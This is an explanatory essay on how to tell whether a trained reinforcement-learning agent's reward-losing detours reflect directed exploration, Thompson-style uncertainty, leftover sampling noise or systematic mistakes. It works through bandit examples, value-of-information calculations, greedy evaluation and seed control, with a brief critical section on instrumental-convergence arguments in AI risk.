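# Telling directed exploration from random wandering in trained agents

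## What a costly detour can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings return a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A trained agent sometimes passes up reward it could have had. It may do this to find something out, or because of noise or error that training never removed, and these can look the same from the outside.

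*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) uses a slot-machine problem in which an agent has 100 pulls to divide among several machines, or arms. The first arm pays 0.5 every time. The others pay 0 on average across the family of problems, but in any one problem some can pay well over 0.5. Suppose an agent that has been collecting its 0.5 pulls an arm it has never tried. Based on the evidence it has, it should expect that pull to earn half a point less than the first arm would, and an observer wants to know why the agent made it.

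The pull is a *reward-losing action*, meaning that its expected immediate reward is lower than that of another available action, given the evidence the agent had at the time. It would still be reward-losing if the new arm happened to give a reward of 2. It is also a *probing action*, because the agent can learn something from its outcome. Many reward-losing actions are not probes, such as pulling a bad arm for the fiftieth time, and some probes sacrifice no expected immediate reward. Neither label explains why the agent acted, since an agent can probe by accident.

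### Learning across tasks and learning within one

An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. Many methods also estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected after taking $a$ in $s$. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value.

To explore a new problem sensibly, an agent needs earlier experience of similar problems. *Meta-reinforcement learning* provides this by training one agent on many related tasks. In the outer loop, the agent plays thousands of different slot-machine problems, and training adjusts its network weights to raise the total reward per problem. Within a single problem the weights stay fixed, but the agent's memory of earlier pulls and payouts changes what it does next. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) describes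 the result as a free-standing learning algorithm that runs inside the network. If the outer loop succeeds completely, that algorithm approximates the best possible use of the evidence, including giving up reward early when later pulls make up for it.

Training often fails to teach agents to explore when exploring loses reward at first. Norman and Clune trained agents on their slot-machine family with RL², a standard meta-reinforcement-learning method, and in four of five runs the agent learned to pull the sure arm all 100 times, scoring exactly 50 points. They argue that a half-trained agent cannot yet return reliably to a good arm after finding one, so exploring only loses reward and training teaches the agent to avoid it. RL² did well when the sure arm gave 0 points instead of 0.5. Norman and Clune's alternative method trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, then joins them.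 It earned close to nothing per pull for about ten pulls, then close to the best available, and averaged 127.7 points.

Exploration can mean two things here. During training, engineers deliberately add variety to the agent's actions so that the weight updates can draw on experience of alternatives. The finished agent's weights are frozen, so its exploration can help only through memory. Randomness that was useful in training may persist in the finished agent without helping it. This *residual randomness* is the main alternative to explaining a detour as purposeful. Norman and Clune removed it by sampling actions during training and always taking the most probable action afterwards, a practice known as *greedy evaluation*.

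Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, separated the two more strictly. They generated all their training data from uniformly random actions, then trained a transformer (the network type behind language models) to estimate the value of each action, with no incentive to explore. They scored the trained agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an agent that already knows the best arm. With three arms and problems that lasted thirty episodes on average, the score was 0.70. It fell to 0.04 when problems averaged one episode, which left almost no chance to use what the agent had learned, and to about zero when the agent's memory was very short. Total reward measures exploration only indirectly, because it does not identify which pulls were probes, but the pattern is what one would expect if the agents were using what they found out.

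### Randomness that serves no purpose at run time

A common source of leftover randomness is the *entropy bonus*, a training reward for keeping action probabilities spread out, which stops the agent from settling too early on one action. Entropy measures the spread:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

It is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. The training objective, which *Soft Q Network* (2019) sets out in nearly this form, adds a weighted entropy term to the reward at each step:

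$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much reward a given amount of spread is worth. For any $\tau$ above zero, the policy that maximises this objective is random. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) derives it as a softmax rule:

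$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\tau)}$$

where $Q$ now counts future entropy as well as future reward. For a single choice the derivation takes one line: maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) + \tau H(\pi)$ with the probabilities summing to one, and the derivative vanishes when $\log \pi(a)$ equals $Q(a)/\tau$ plus a constant.

In a simplified version of the opening case, the sure arm pays 0.5 and one other arm has an expected payout of 0. The softmax agent pulls the other arm 27% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 0.7% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. The 27% rate is optimal under the agent's training objective, not a failure of training. At that rate, the agent loses 0.13 in expected reward per pull and collects 0.29 in bonus. But the softmax formula uses only each arm's expected payout, so an arm with a thousand pulls and an average payout of 0 gets the same 27% as an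 untried arm with the same expected payout.

The bonus acts only during training. Detours appear later because the agent samples its actions from the spread-out policy that the bonus produced. A policy can also be spread out without a bonus if training stopped early or if two actions have such similar values that training did little to separate them. For language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats sampling temperature as a control on exploration during generation and the entropy bonus as a control during training, where too small a weight lets variety collapse and too large a weight leaves excessive randomness.

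*Epsilon-greedy* is cruder because how often it takes a detour doesn't depend on how much reward it expects to lose. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks uniformly from all $K$ actions, so every action has a probability of at least $\epsilon/K$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares it with softmax for two actions, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$. When the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy picks the worse action 5% of the time and softmax picks it 45% of the time. When they are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still picks the worse action 5% of the time, while softmax almost never does.

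In robotics, engineers often add random noise to the motor commands. Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* that fresh noise at every step explores poorly, because the policy in effect changes its plan each time. Their method draws one random vector per episode and feeds it to the policy throughout, so that the robot's behavior stays consistent. A variant of epsilon-greedy gets a similar effect by repeating a randomly chosen action for several steps. An observer who sees a robot head steadily for a far corner may well call that purposeful, but the choice of corner came from a random draw, so persistence is weak evidence of purpose.

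### Underfitting and systematic mistakes

*Underfitting* means that training has not brought the agent close to the best policy the task allows, perhaps because it was too short or the network too small. Binz and Schulz varied the degree of underfitting by limiting how much information the network's weights could hold, measured in nats (a unit like the bit). They trained agents on two-armed problems of ten pulls each and fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices. Below 100 nats, the agents were noisy and followed estimated reward only loosely. Above 100 nats, their randomness began to track their uncertainty, and from about 1,000 nats they also slightly preferred the less known arm. The agents differed only in capacity and trained on the same problems for the same reward. A weak agent's detours can therefore be noise even where a stronger agent with the same training would explore.

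A *systematic mistake* needs no randomness. The agent has a wrong estimate or a bad habit and reliably takes the inferior action. Binz and Schulz reanalyse a human example, the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people make 100 choices among four options. Two lose 25 points per choice on average and two gain 25. Healthy people gradually shift toward the good options. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, keep choosing the bad ones. Low-capacity agents also chose the bad options more often than high-capacity agents. Early in the task such a choice might look like curiosity about a risky option, but by the ninetieth choice there is very little left to learn.

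Measures of exploration can fail to distinguish directed exploration from wandering. In a grid world with hidden rewards, Norman and Clune used the number of moves as a stand-in for exploration. HyperX, one of their comparison methods, produced agents that moved far more than the other comparison agents, but mostly onto squares they had already visited.

### Detours that depend on what the agent does not know

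In *directed exploration*, an agent chooses an option because it is uncertain about that option and what it learns could help later. The standard method is the *upper-confidence-bound* rule, which adds to each option's estimated reward a bonus that grows with the uncertainty about it, then picks the option with the highest total. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two restaurants with equal expected quality, where the rule picks the new one. The rule only approximates directed exploration, since with a fixed bonus it would pick the new restaurant even on the diner's last night in town, when learning about it can't help later.

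*Random exploration* means trying options through variability in choice. This variability is fixed in softmax and epsilon-greedy, but grows with uncertainty in *Thompson sampling*. A Thompson sampling agent keeps a *belief*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with the same observations would assign to the unknown facts. At each choice, it draws one possible world from the belief and acts as if that world were real. When the belief is spread over many possible worlds, the draws vary and so do the choices, and both vary less as evidence accumulates.

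The two-armed example shows that these rules differ widely but can be hard to tell apart on a first pull. Suppose the belief about the new arm starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 100 pulls that average 0 shrink that deviation to about 0.1.

| Rule | Chance of pulling the new arm, never tried | Same, after 100 pulls averaging 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 5% | 5% |
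| Softmax, $\tau = 0.5$ | 27% | 27% |
| Thompson sampling | 31% | practically 0 |
| Upper confidence bound, bonus of one standard deviation | 100% | 0 |

At the outset, softmax and Thompson sampling are almost indistinguishable. Only the second column separates them.

Thompson sampling falls between directed exploration and random wandering. Its detours depend on the agent's uncertainty and stop when that uncertainty is gone, which no fixed noise can imitate. Yet the agent ignores whether the answer will be useful, and would pull the new arm 31% of the time even with a single pull left. With two arms, it also doesn't favor uncertainty for its own sake, because the arm with the higher estimated reward is always the more likely choice. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* notes that this property breaks down with more than two arms. If two arms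 have beliefs with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and a third has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, Thompson sampling picks the third about 47% of the time and each of the others about 26%, so the arm with the lowest expected reward is chosen most often.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the practical difference with a problem in which one action gives a reward of 1. Another gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the two are equally likely at the start. All the rest give slightly less than 1, and the agent knows this. A Thompson sampler tries the unknown action with probability one half, and after one try it knows the reward. With 100 actions, a shortfall of 0.01 and $\tau = 1$, a softmax agent picks the unknown action less than 0.4% of the time. It nearly always picks one of the 98 slightly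 inferior actions, which lose reward and give it no new information.

Training can apparently produce the middle case without rewarding it directly. Rentschler and Roberts retrained their agents to maximize only the current episode's reward, which removes any training pressure to gather information for later episodes. In the slot-machine problems, the agents explored about as well as before, varying their choices at first and settling down as they gained experience. Rentschler and Roberts conjecture that the network uses irregularities in its long input to produce something like draws from a belief, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. In a grid world, where exploration takes many steps to bring a benefit, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

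Human behavior complicates the picture further, because people choose more randomly when information is more useful. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines with either one or six free choices to come. The number of free choices left, called the *horizon*, determines how much use people can make of new information. Neural networks predicted 81% of people's first free choices at the short horizon but only 73% at the long one, where exploring was more useful.

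### Why the cause matters for AI risk

Arguments about AI risk often rest on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives survival and acquiring resources as examples, and information-gathering is often added to the list. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends including it because an agent that receives free information can always act as it would have without it, so the information never narrows its options. This is close to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value to an agent that maximises expected utility. But the same paper grants that real information is almost never free, and Good's theorem does not predict that an agent will give something up to get it.

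An experiment in which a trained agent does give up reward would therefore be informative, provided it did so to try options it was uncertain about. An agent that detours because of leftover softmax temperature would do so just as often in an environment with nothing to learn, so its detours are no evidence that training produced information-seeking. Thompson sampling is evidence that an agent is sensitive to uncertainty, but not that it has learned to value information for later use. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would pursue instrumental subgoals to a catastrophic degree, and even clearly directed exploration on a slot machine, where an agent gives up half a point to try an unfamiliar arm, does little to repair those arguments.

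A single pull fits every explanation, and one agent can have several causes at once. It may explore through its memory and also have leftover noise. Changing the unknown, the stakes or the noise can help separate the explanations, because they predict different responses. Telling the agent the new arm's reward should stop the detours of an agent that was trying to learn it, but not those of an epsilon-greedy agent. Doubling the sure reward should cut the softmax agent's detours from 27% to 12% and have no effect on epsilon-greedy ones. Making the agent always take its most probable action should not remove a systematic mistake.

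## Working out what the information costs and what it is worth

Before asking why an agent made a detour, an observer has to establish that it was one. This means calculating how much immediate reward the action gave up and how much later reward the agent could gain from what it learned. If the action gave up no reward, there is no detour to explain. If the information could never lead to enough later reward to make up for the loss, an agent that maximises reward would not have chosen the action to get it, and noise or a mistake is the more likely cause.

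An observer can do both calculations by hand in a small problem. An agent chooses repeatedly between two arms. The known arm gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The unknown arm gives 1 or 0, with a fixed success rate that the agent does not know. At the start, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from a pull.

### Judging the loss by the agent's evidence

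Write $b$ for the agent's belief and $r(b,a)$ for the reward it should expect from action $a$ under that belief. The cost of an action is its shortfall from the best immediate option:

$$c(b,a) = \max_{a'} r(b,a') - r(b,a)$$

Trying the unknown arm first costs 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The hidden rate does not enter into it.

An observer who set up the experiment does know the hidden rate, and a common performance score called *regret* makes it easy to use that knowledge by mistake. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) defines regret as the gap between the best arm's true average and the chosen arm's, added up over all pulls. If the hidden rate is 0.9, regret is 0.3 for every safe pull and zero for the gamble. Averaging regret over all the rates the belief allows removes the distortion. The known arm then has an expected regret of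 0.08 per pull and the unknown arm 0.18, and the difference is the cost of 0.1.

The belief changes with every outcome. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possible world $\omega$ by how likely that world made the observed reward, then rescales:

$$b'(\omega) \propto b(\omega)\, p(r \mid a, \omega)$$

For the unknown arm, it is enough to count. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the agent should expect the next pull to pay

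$$m(s,f) = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

One success raises the unknown arm's expected reward from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. After a single success, the unknown arm is the better immediate choice, so pulling it again no longer sacrifices expected immediate reward. To calculate how much reward an agent gives up on its fifth pull, an observer therefore has to update the estimates using the results of the first four.

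### What a perfect answer would be worth

Suppose someone could tell the agent the unknown arm's exact rate. With probability 0.6 the rate is below 0.6 and the agent stays with the known arm. Otherwise it switches to the unknown arm, whose rate then averages 0.8. Its expected reward per pull is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is 0.08 more than without this information.

That gain is the *value of perfect information*. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) defines it, following Howard (1966), as the reward a decision maker would give up to have the uncertainty resolved. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) uses this value to decide when to explore, by comparing it with the expected reward lost by taking an action that currently looks worse.

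No probe can be worth more than learning the exact rate. With two pulls left, only one remains after the probe, so the information is worth at most 0.08. That is less than the 0.1 the probe gives up, so a sensible agent would not probe. With three pulls left, the limit is 0.16, which no longer rules out the probe, but a real pull shows only one success or failure, not the exact rate.

### Making the belief part of the state

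To find what a single pull is worth, the agent has to account for how what it learns will affect its later choices. The *Bayes-adaptive* formulation does this by treating the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define each state as where the agent physically is together with everything it has observed so far. This history determines the agent's belief, so the agent can treat the unknown fact as a matter of chance, with a known probability for each outcome and a known belief after each one.

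In a slot-machine problem the physical situation never changes, so the belief and the number of pulls left are enough. Let $V_n(b)$ be the most reward the agent can expect from $n$ remaining pulls. Then

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big( r(b,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(b')\big] \Big), \qquad V_0 = 0$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the outcome of $a$. The value of information of an action is the expected gain on the later pulls from having its outcome:

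$$\mathrm{VOI}_n(b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(b')\big] - V_{n-1}(b)$$

The agent learns nothing from the known arm, so that arm's value of information is zero. Trying the unknown arm is therefore worthwhile exactly when its value of information exceeds the expected immediate reward the agent gives up by trying it. If the agent could learn from both arms, the observer would also have to compare their values of information.

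For the two-arm problem, the recursion is short enough to solve on paper:

$$V_n(s,f) = \max\Big\{0.6\,n,\;\; m + m\,V_{n-1}(s+1,f) + (1-m)\,V_{n-1}(s,f+1)\Big\}$$

with $m = m(s,f)$. The first option is simply the known arm for all remaining pulls. It needs no further branches because, as *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) states for problems of this kind, once the known arm is the best choice it remains so. Pulling it leaves the belief where it was and uses up a pull.

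Take three pulls left. If the first try succeeds, the agent expects 2/3 from the second pull. After another success it expects 3/4 from the last pull, and after a failure it returns to the known arm for 0.6. The two pulls are together worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367. If the first try fails, the agent takes the known arm twice, for 1.2. Trying the unknown arm is therefore worth

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.367 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 1.783$$

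against 1.8 for the known arm throughout. With four pulls left, the same calculation gives 2.067 after a success and 1.8 after a failure, so trying the unknown arm is worth 2.433 against 2.4. The best first move changes at four.

| Pulls left | Known arm throughout | Unknown arm first | Value of information (cost 0.1) | Break-even known payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
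| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 0.033 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 0.083 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 0.133 | 0.616 |

An agent that wrongly plays safe with four pulls left loses 0.033, about 1.4% of what it could have earned, and training does little to correct an error that small. An agent's choice with three or four pulls left is therefore weak evidence about how it explores, whereas the right choice is clear with one pull left or with forty.

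When actions also move the agent, a detour can be worthwhile because of where it leads as well as what it reveals. Lidayan and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing the same physical position with and without the gathered information. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed 21 points, or lose 5 points crawling to a bush that has better food in one case out of ten. The best policy is to check the bush and come back if it is empty when later reward counts for enough, and to stay on the weed when later reward counts for little. An agent that doesn't explore may therefore have correctly judged that the information isn't worth the lost points.

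### When the exact answer is out of reach

The number of calculations in the recursion grows quickly with the number of unknown arms. The formula in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives about 1.1 billion calculations for three unknown treatments and 100 patients. Most tasks that involve movement or language are far too complex to solve exactly, so observers use substitutes.

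The best-known one is the *Gittins index*, which builds on the last column of the table. That column gives the known payout at which the agent would be indifferent between the two arms, and so converts an uncertain arm into an equivalent certain one. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) presents the index as a general principle for decisions under uncertainty. The agent computes an index for each arm separately and pulls the arm with the highest index. By Villar and colleagues' formula, the same three-treatment trial needs fewer than 5,000 calculations.

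An arm's index can be well above its expected reward. Villar and colleagues give an arm with a uniform prior an index of 0.811 when 40 pulls remain and 0.856 when 80 remain. With 40 pulls left, an agent should therefore pass up a certain reward of 0.8 to try an arm with an expected reward of 0.5. The expected loss of 0.3 on that pull looks like a mistake if you consider only the immediate reward.

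Gittins proved the rule optimal for independent arms when the horizon is infinite and each reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. For a fixed number of pulls, as Lattimore explains, it is optimal with one known and one unknown arm but not in general. It is still a good approximation, though the arm it picks can depend on how many pulls remain. Villar and colleagues' tables include an arm with an expected payout of 0.4 and little evidence, and another with an expected payout of 0.5 and more evidence. The less-tested arm has the higher index when 80 pulls remain, but the other arm's index is slightly higher when 40 remain.

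*One-step lookahead* is simpler and less reliable. It values an action as if the agent could learn from it once and then had to commit. In the two-arm problem with four pulls left, it gives 2.4 for either first move. It leaves out the extra 0.033 the agent gains by trying the unknown arm first, because it doesn't let the agent go back to the known arm after a success and then a failure.

Scully and Terenin show that one-step lookahead can also pick the wrong probe. An agent holds a prize of 10 and can open either or both of two boxes, paying 1 for each, before keeping the best prize it has found. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. Opening only box 1 gains 1 on average, and opening only box 2 gains 0.6. One-step lookahead therefore opens box 1 first, opens box 2 only if box 1 is empty, and earns 11.3 on average. The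 optimal agent opens the boxes in the reverse order, stops if it finds the 18, and earns 11.4. An observer who used one-step lookahead as the standard would record the optimal agent's first move as an error. In other versions of the problem, the gap in reward can be arbitrarily large.

### Which prior to credit the agent with

All of these figures depend on the starting belief. Suppose the agent begins as if it had already seen one success and one failure from the unknown arm. It still expects a success rate of 0.5 but considers extreme rates less likely. Running the same recursion from that belief moves the switch from four pulls to seven. An observer who assumed the wrong starting belief would misjudge a probe at four, five or six pulls.

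The natural prior for an agent that has learned across many tasks is the distribution of tasks it trained on. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that training on sampled tasks leads an agent to act as if it held that distribution as its prior. When Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents with optimal ones in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, they drew the arms' success rates uniformly, so the right prior was known exactly. If the unknown arms in training had given an average reward of 0.7, an agent that chose one over a certain reward of 0.6 would simply be taking the option with the higher expected reward.

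The choice is harder when nobody controls the earlier experience. People play the Iowa Gambling Task only once, so Binz and Schulz had to invent a family of similar problems for training their agents, with gains and average penalties drawn between 0 and 150. A different family would have changed what counted as good play. For language-model agents, whose training covers a very wide range of text and tasks, *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) estimates the probabilities from task data and gives them to the agent, which weighs the cost of exploring further against its expected value. An observer then knows what prior the agent received, but not whether the agent used it.

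### Long probes and the chance baseline

Information often lies several moves away. If an agent has to make six particular moves in a row to reach it, and has four actions to choose from each time, uniformly random play succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{4096}$$

An agent that completes the sequence in half its episodes is not choosing actions uniformly at random. One completion is much weaker evidence, since a uniformly random agent has a 22% chance of completing the sequence at least once in 1,000 episodes.

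Uniform play is also the wrong comparison for an agent that favors certain actions. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ takes its favorite action 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time. If none of the six moves is its favorite, it completes the sequence about once in four billion tries. If four of the six are, it does so about once in 2,200 tries, more often than a uniformly random agent.

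*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of random perturbation *dithering* and presents a problem where it fails. An agent starts at the top left of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns and drops one row with each move, going left or right. Going right all the way leads to a chest that is equally likely to hold a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1. These moves reduce the agent's return by 0.01 in total. Finding out what the chest holds therefore loses 0.01 on average, but if it holds the reward, the agent can collect 0.99 in every later episode. The expected gain is about 0.5 per remaining episode.

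Even so, a dithering agent almost never reaches the chest, because one wrong move ruins the dive and its estimates favor going left. Osband and colleagues show that the expected learning time grows as $2^N$. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts this at about a million episodes for a grid of size 20 and $10^{15}$ for a grid of size 50. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise needs at most $N$ episodes. A Thompson sampling agent that makes one draw per episode needs at most $2N$ in expectation.

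An agent that seeks information only one move ahead also fails. Once it knows which action means "right" in a given square, moving right there loses a little reward and reveals nothing new, so it stops moving right. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for behavior that accounts for what an action allows the agent to learn later. An observer who evaluates each move separately makes the same error as the one-step agent and records a series of small, pointless losses. Avoiding this error requires comparing the reward lost with the information gained over the whole dive.

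Simple counting also fails when many routes lead to the information. On an open grid, a square three steps right and three steps down has 20 shortest routes, so the chance of reaching it in six random moves is about 1 in 205, compared with 1 in 4,096 if there were only one route. Extra time, walls and doors change the odds again. The practical solution is to run random policies in the environment and count how often they reach the information. One of these policies should take each action as often as the agent does overall but ignore what it observes, so that a habit of heading right is not mistaken for directed exploration.

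Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, mapped every state of 155 environments drawn from common benchmarks. In the worst case, an agent with $A$ actions and $T$ steps may have to try nearly all $A^T$ sequences. But in about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could play optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would bring the most reward on average if all its later moves were random. In most of these environments, random play is far more informative than the worst case implies, so an agent's success there is poor evidence that it searched deliberately.

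### Information that comes by accident

Some actions inform the agent even if it has no use for the information. In Osband and colleagues' grid, the agent does not know at first which of its two actions means "right" in each square, so every move from a new square teaches it something. This makes almost every early move informative, even for an agent that chooses at random.

The same problem arises when the agent can gather information without giving up any expected reward. If the known arm gave an average reward of 0.4 instead of 0.6, an agent that cared only about the next reward would choose the unknown arm and learn about it anyway. At 0.6, the first pull of the unknown arm does sacrifice expected reward, but after a success the next pull does not. After a success and then a failure, the unknown arm's expected reward is back to 0.5. If two pulls remain, the agent should return to the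 known arm, for an expected total of 1.2, because pulling the unknown arm again would lower that total to 1.1. An agent that keeps pulling the unknown arm at that point is still gathering information, but it gives up more expected reward than the information can add.

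## Removing and measuring the randomness

Comparing the reward lost on a detour with the value of its information shows whether the detour could have been worth making, but not why the agent made it. An agent can pull the unknown arm at exactly the right moment by chance. The next step is to remove the randomness where possible and measure what remains.

A running agent can have three sources of randomness. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. Some agents also feed random numbers into the network. The environment is often random too, as in a bandit task, where chance determines the reward from each pull.

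### Always taking the most probable action

Greedy evaluation removes the first source. The agent keeps its weights and its memory, but instead of drawing an action it takes

$$\mathrm{Greed}(\pi, s) \in \arg\max_a \pi(a|s)$$

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the greedy policy with a fixed tie-breaking rule, so the same situation always leads to the same action. It describes training with sampled actions and then deploying the greedy policy as common practice, both for language models and in deep reinforcement learning generally.

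If a detour disappears under greedy evaluation, sampling produced it, but the sampling may still have been useful because it can be the agent's only means of exploring. In the earlier problem, a known arm gives 0.6 points per pull and an unknown arm has a success rate that could be anything from 0 to 1. The unknown arm is better with probability 0.4, so a Thompson sampling agent tries it first 40% of the time. The greedy version takes the known arm, learns nothing from it, and so keeps taking it. Over 40 pulls it scores 24 points, while an agent that knew the unknown arm's rate from the start would expect 27.2.

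Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer on many five-armed bandit problems to predict the best arm from a history of pulls and payouts. They never trained it to explore, but its output for each arm approximates the probability that the arm is best given the history, so sampling an action from those probabilities amounts to Thompson sampling. When it sampled its actions, the agent did as well as Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules, which people designed for exploration. Lee and colleagues took the most probable action only when the agent worked from a fixed set of past data and had nothing to gain from exploring.

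A detour that persists under greedy evaluation may be directed exploration, but it may also be a fixed mistake or a near-tie that greedy evaluation has turned into a consistent choice. For example, an agent that gives the unknown arm a probability of 51% and the known arm 49% switches between them when it samples, but its greedy version pulls the unknown arm every time and so appears to strongly prefer it.

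*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows that language models can stick with an arbitrary choice. The models chose repeatedly between two arms, X and Y, that gave rewards equally often. They almost always began with X, and early wins there encouraged them to stay. With the most restrictive sampling settings, Gemini 2.5 chose X 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across runs. That is close to the largest spread a proportion can have, so most runs must have stayed almost entirely with one arm. People doing the same task split their choices evenly, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

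Greedy evaluation can reverse an agent's preference. Suppose three buttons move a character left and one moves it right, and the agent gives each left button a 20% probability and the right button 40%. The agent goes left 60% of the time when it samples, but always goes right when it acts greedily. The same could happen in ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that the games offer 15 buttons but only 4 to 11 distinct actions, and that 32–66% of the agents' measured entropy came from spreading probability over buttons with identical effects.

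### When an agent does worse without its noise

Keshari trained six agents on each of eight ProcGen games and ran every finished agent twice on the same new levels, once sampling actions and once choosing them greedily. A third set of runs used uniformly random play.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
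| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the sampled agents scored five times as much as random play, while the greedy versions of the same agents scored less than random play in all six runs. This gap does not show that the agents explored through their randomness, because they choose each action from the current image and keep no memory of earlier steps, so they could not have stored anything that a random move revealed. Keshari suggests, without isolating the effect, that the greedy agent commits to whichever action narrowly leads and gets stuck repeating a failing path, whereas a random move would eventually free it.

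Keshari also checked whether buttons with identical effects caused the low scores, by adding up their probabilities before picking the most probable action. This changed the chosen action on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but scores in both games stayed below those of random play.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player has to press "Fire" after losing a life to launch the next ball. As *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains, an agent that always chooses some other action at that point will wait forever. A little randomness gets it unstuck, but the agent learns nothing from this.

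A drop in score under greedy evaluation therefore has at least two explanations, which can be partly separated by running the greedy agent again with a small share of uniformly random actions that ignore its history. If the score recovers, some randomness helped, but the agent gained little from its own way of distributing it. If the score recovers only when actions are sampled from the agent's own probabilities, it matters when the agent varies its choices, as it does for a Thompson sampler. The Heist agents don't need this test because their sampled scores were indistinguishable from random play, so the drop from 2.88 to 0.45 under greedy selection shows only how badly greedy selection did.

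The value of randomness also changes as training proceeds. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot that had to twist a light bulb. At each decision the robot's policy proposed eight candidate movements, with extra randomness, and a second network picked the one it rated highest. This cut the average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9 for the earliest of three successive versions of the policy, but made both later versions worse. The second network's selection accounts for some of the early gain, so the result does not isolate the effect of randomness. But the reversal suggests that extra variety helps a policy with large errors and disturbs one that has nearly converged.

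### Fixing the seed and replaying the history

Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Fixing every seed makes a run repeatable, which is useful for studying a rare detour, but it does not remove the noise. An epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed seed makes the same accidental detour at the same moment in every run, so the detour could look intentional.

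Comparing runs with different seeds is more informative when only one source of randomness varies. If the environment's seed is fixed and the agent's seed changes, any difference between runs began with the agent's own random draws. The agent and the environment need separate random number generators for this, because if they share one, an extra draw by the agent shifts the random numbers used for every later payout.

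Leaving the environment's seed uncontrolled can also change a conclusion. ProcGen picks evaluation levels at random unless the experimenter fixes them. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three different draws of levels, the p-value for the difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depended on the draw.

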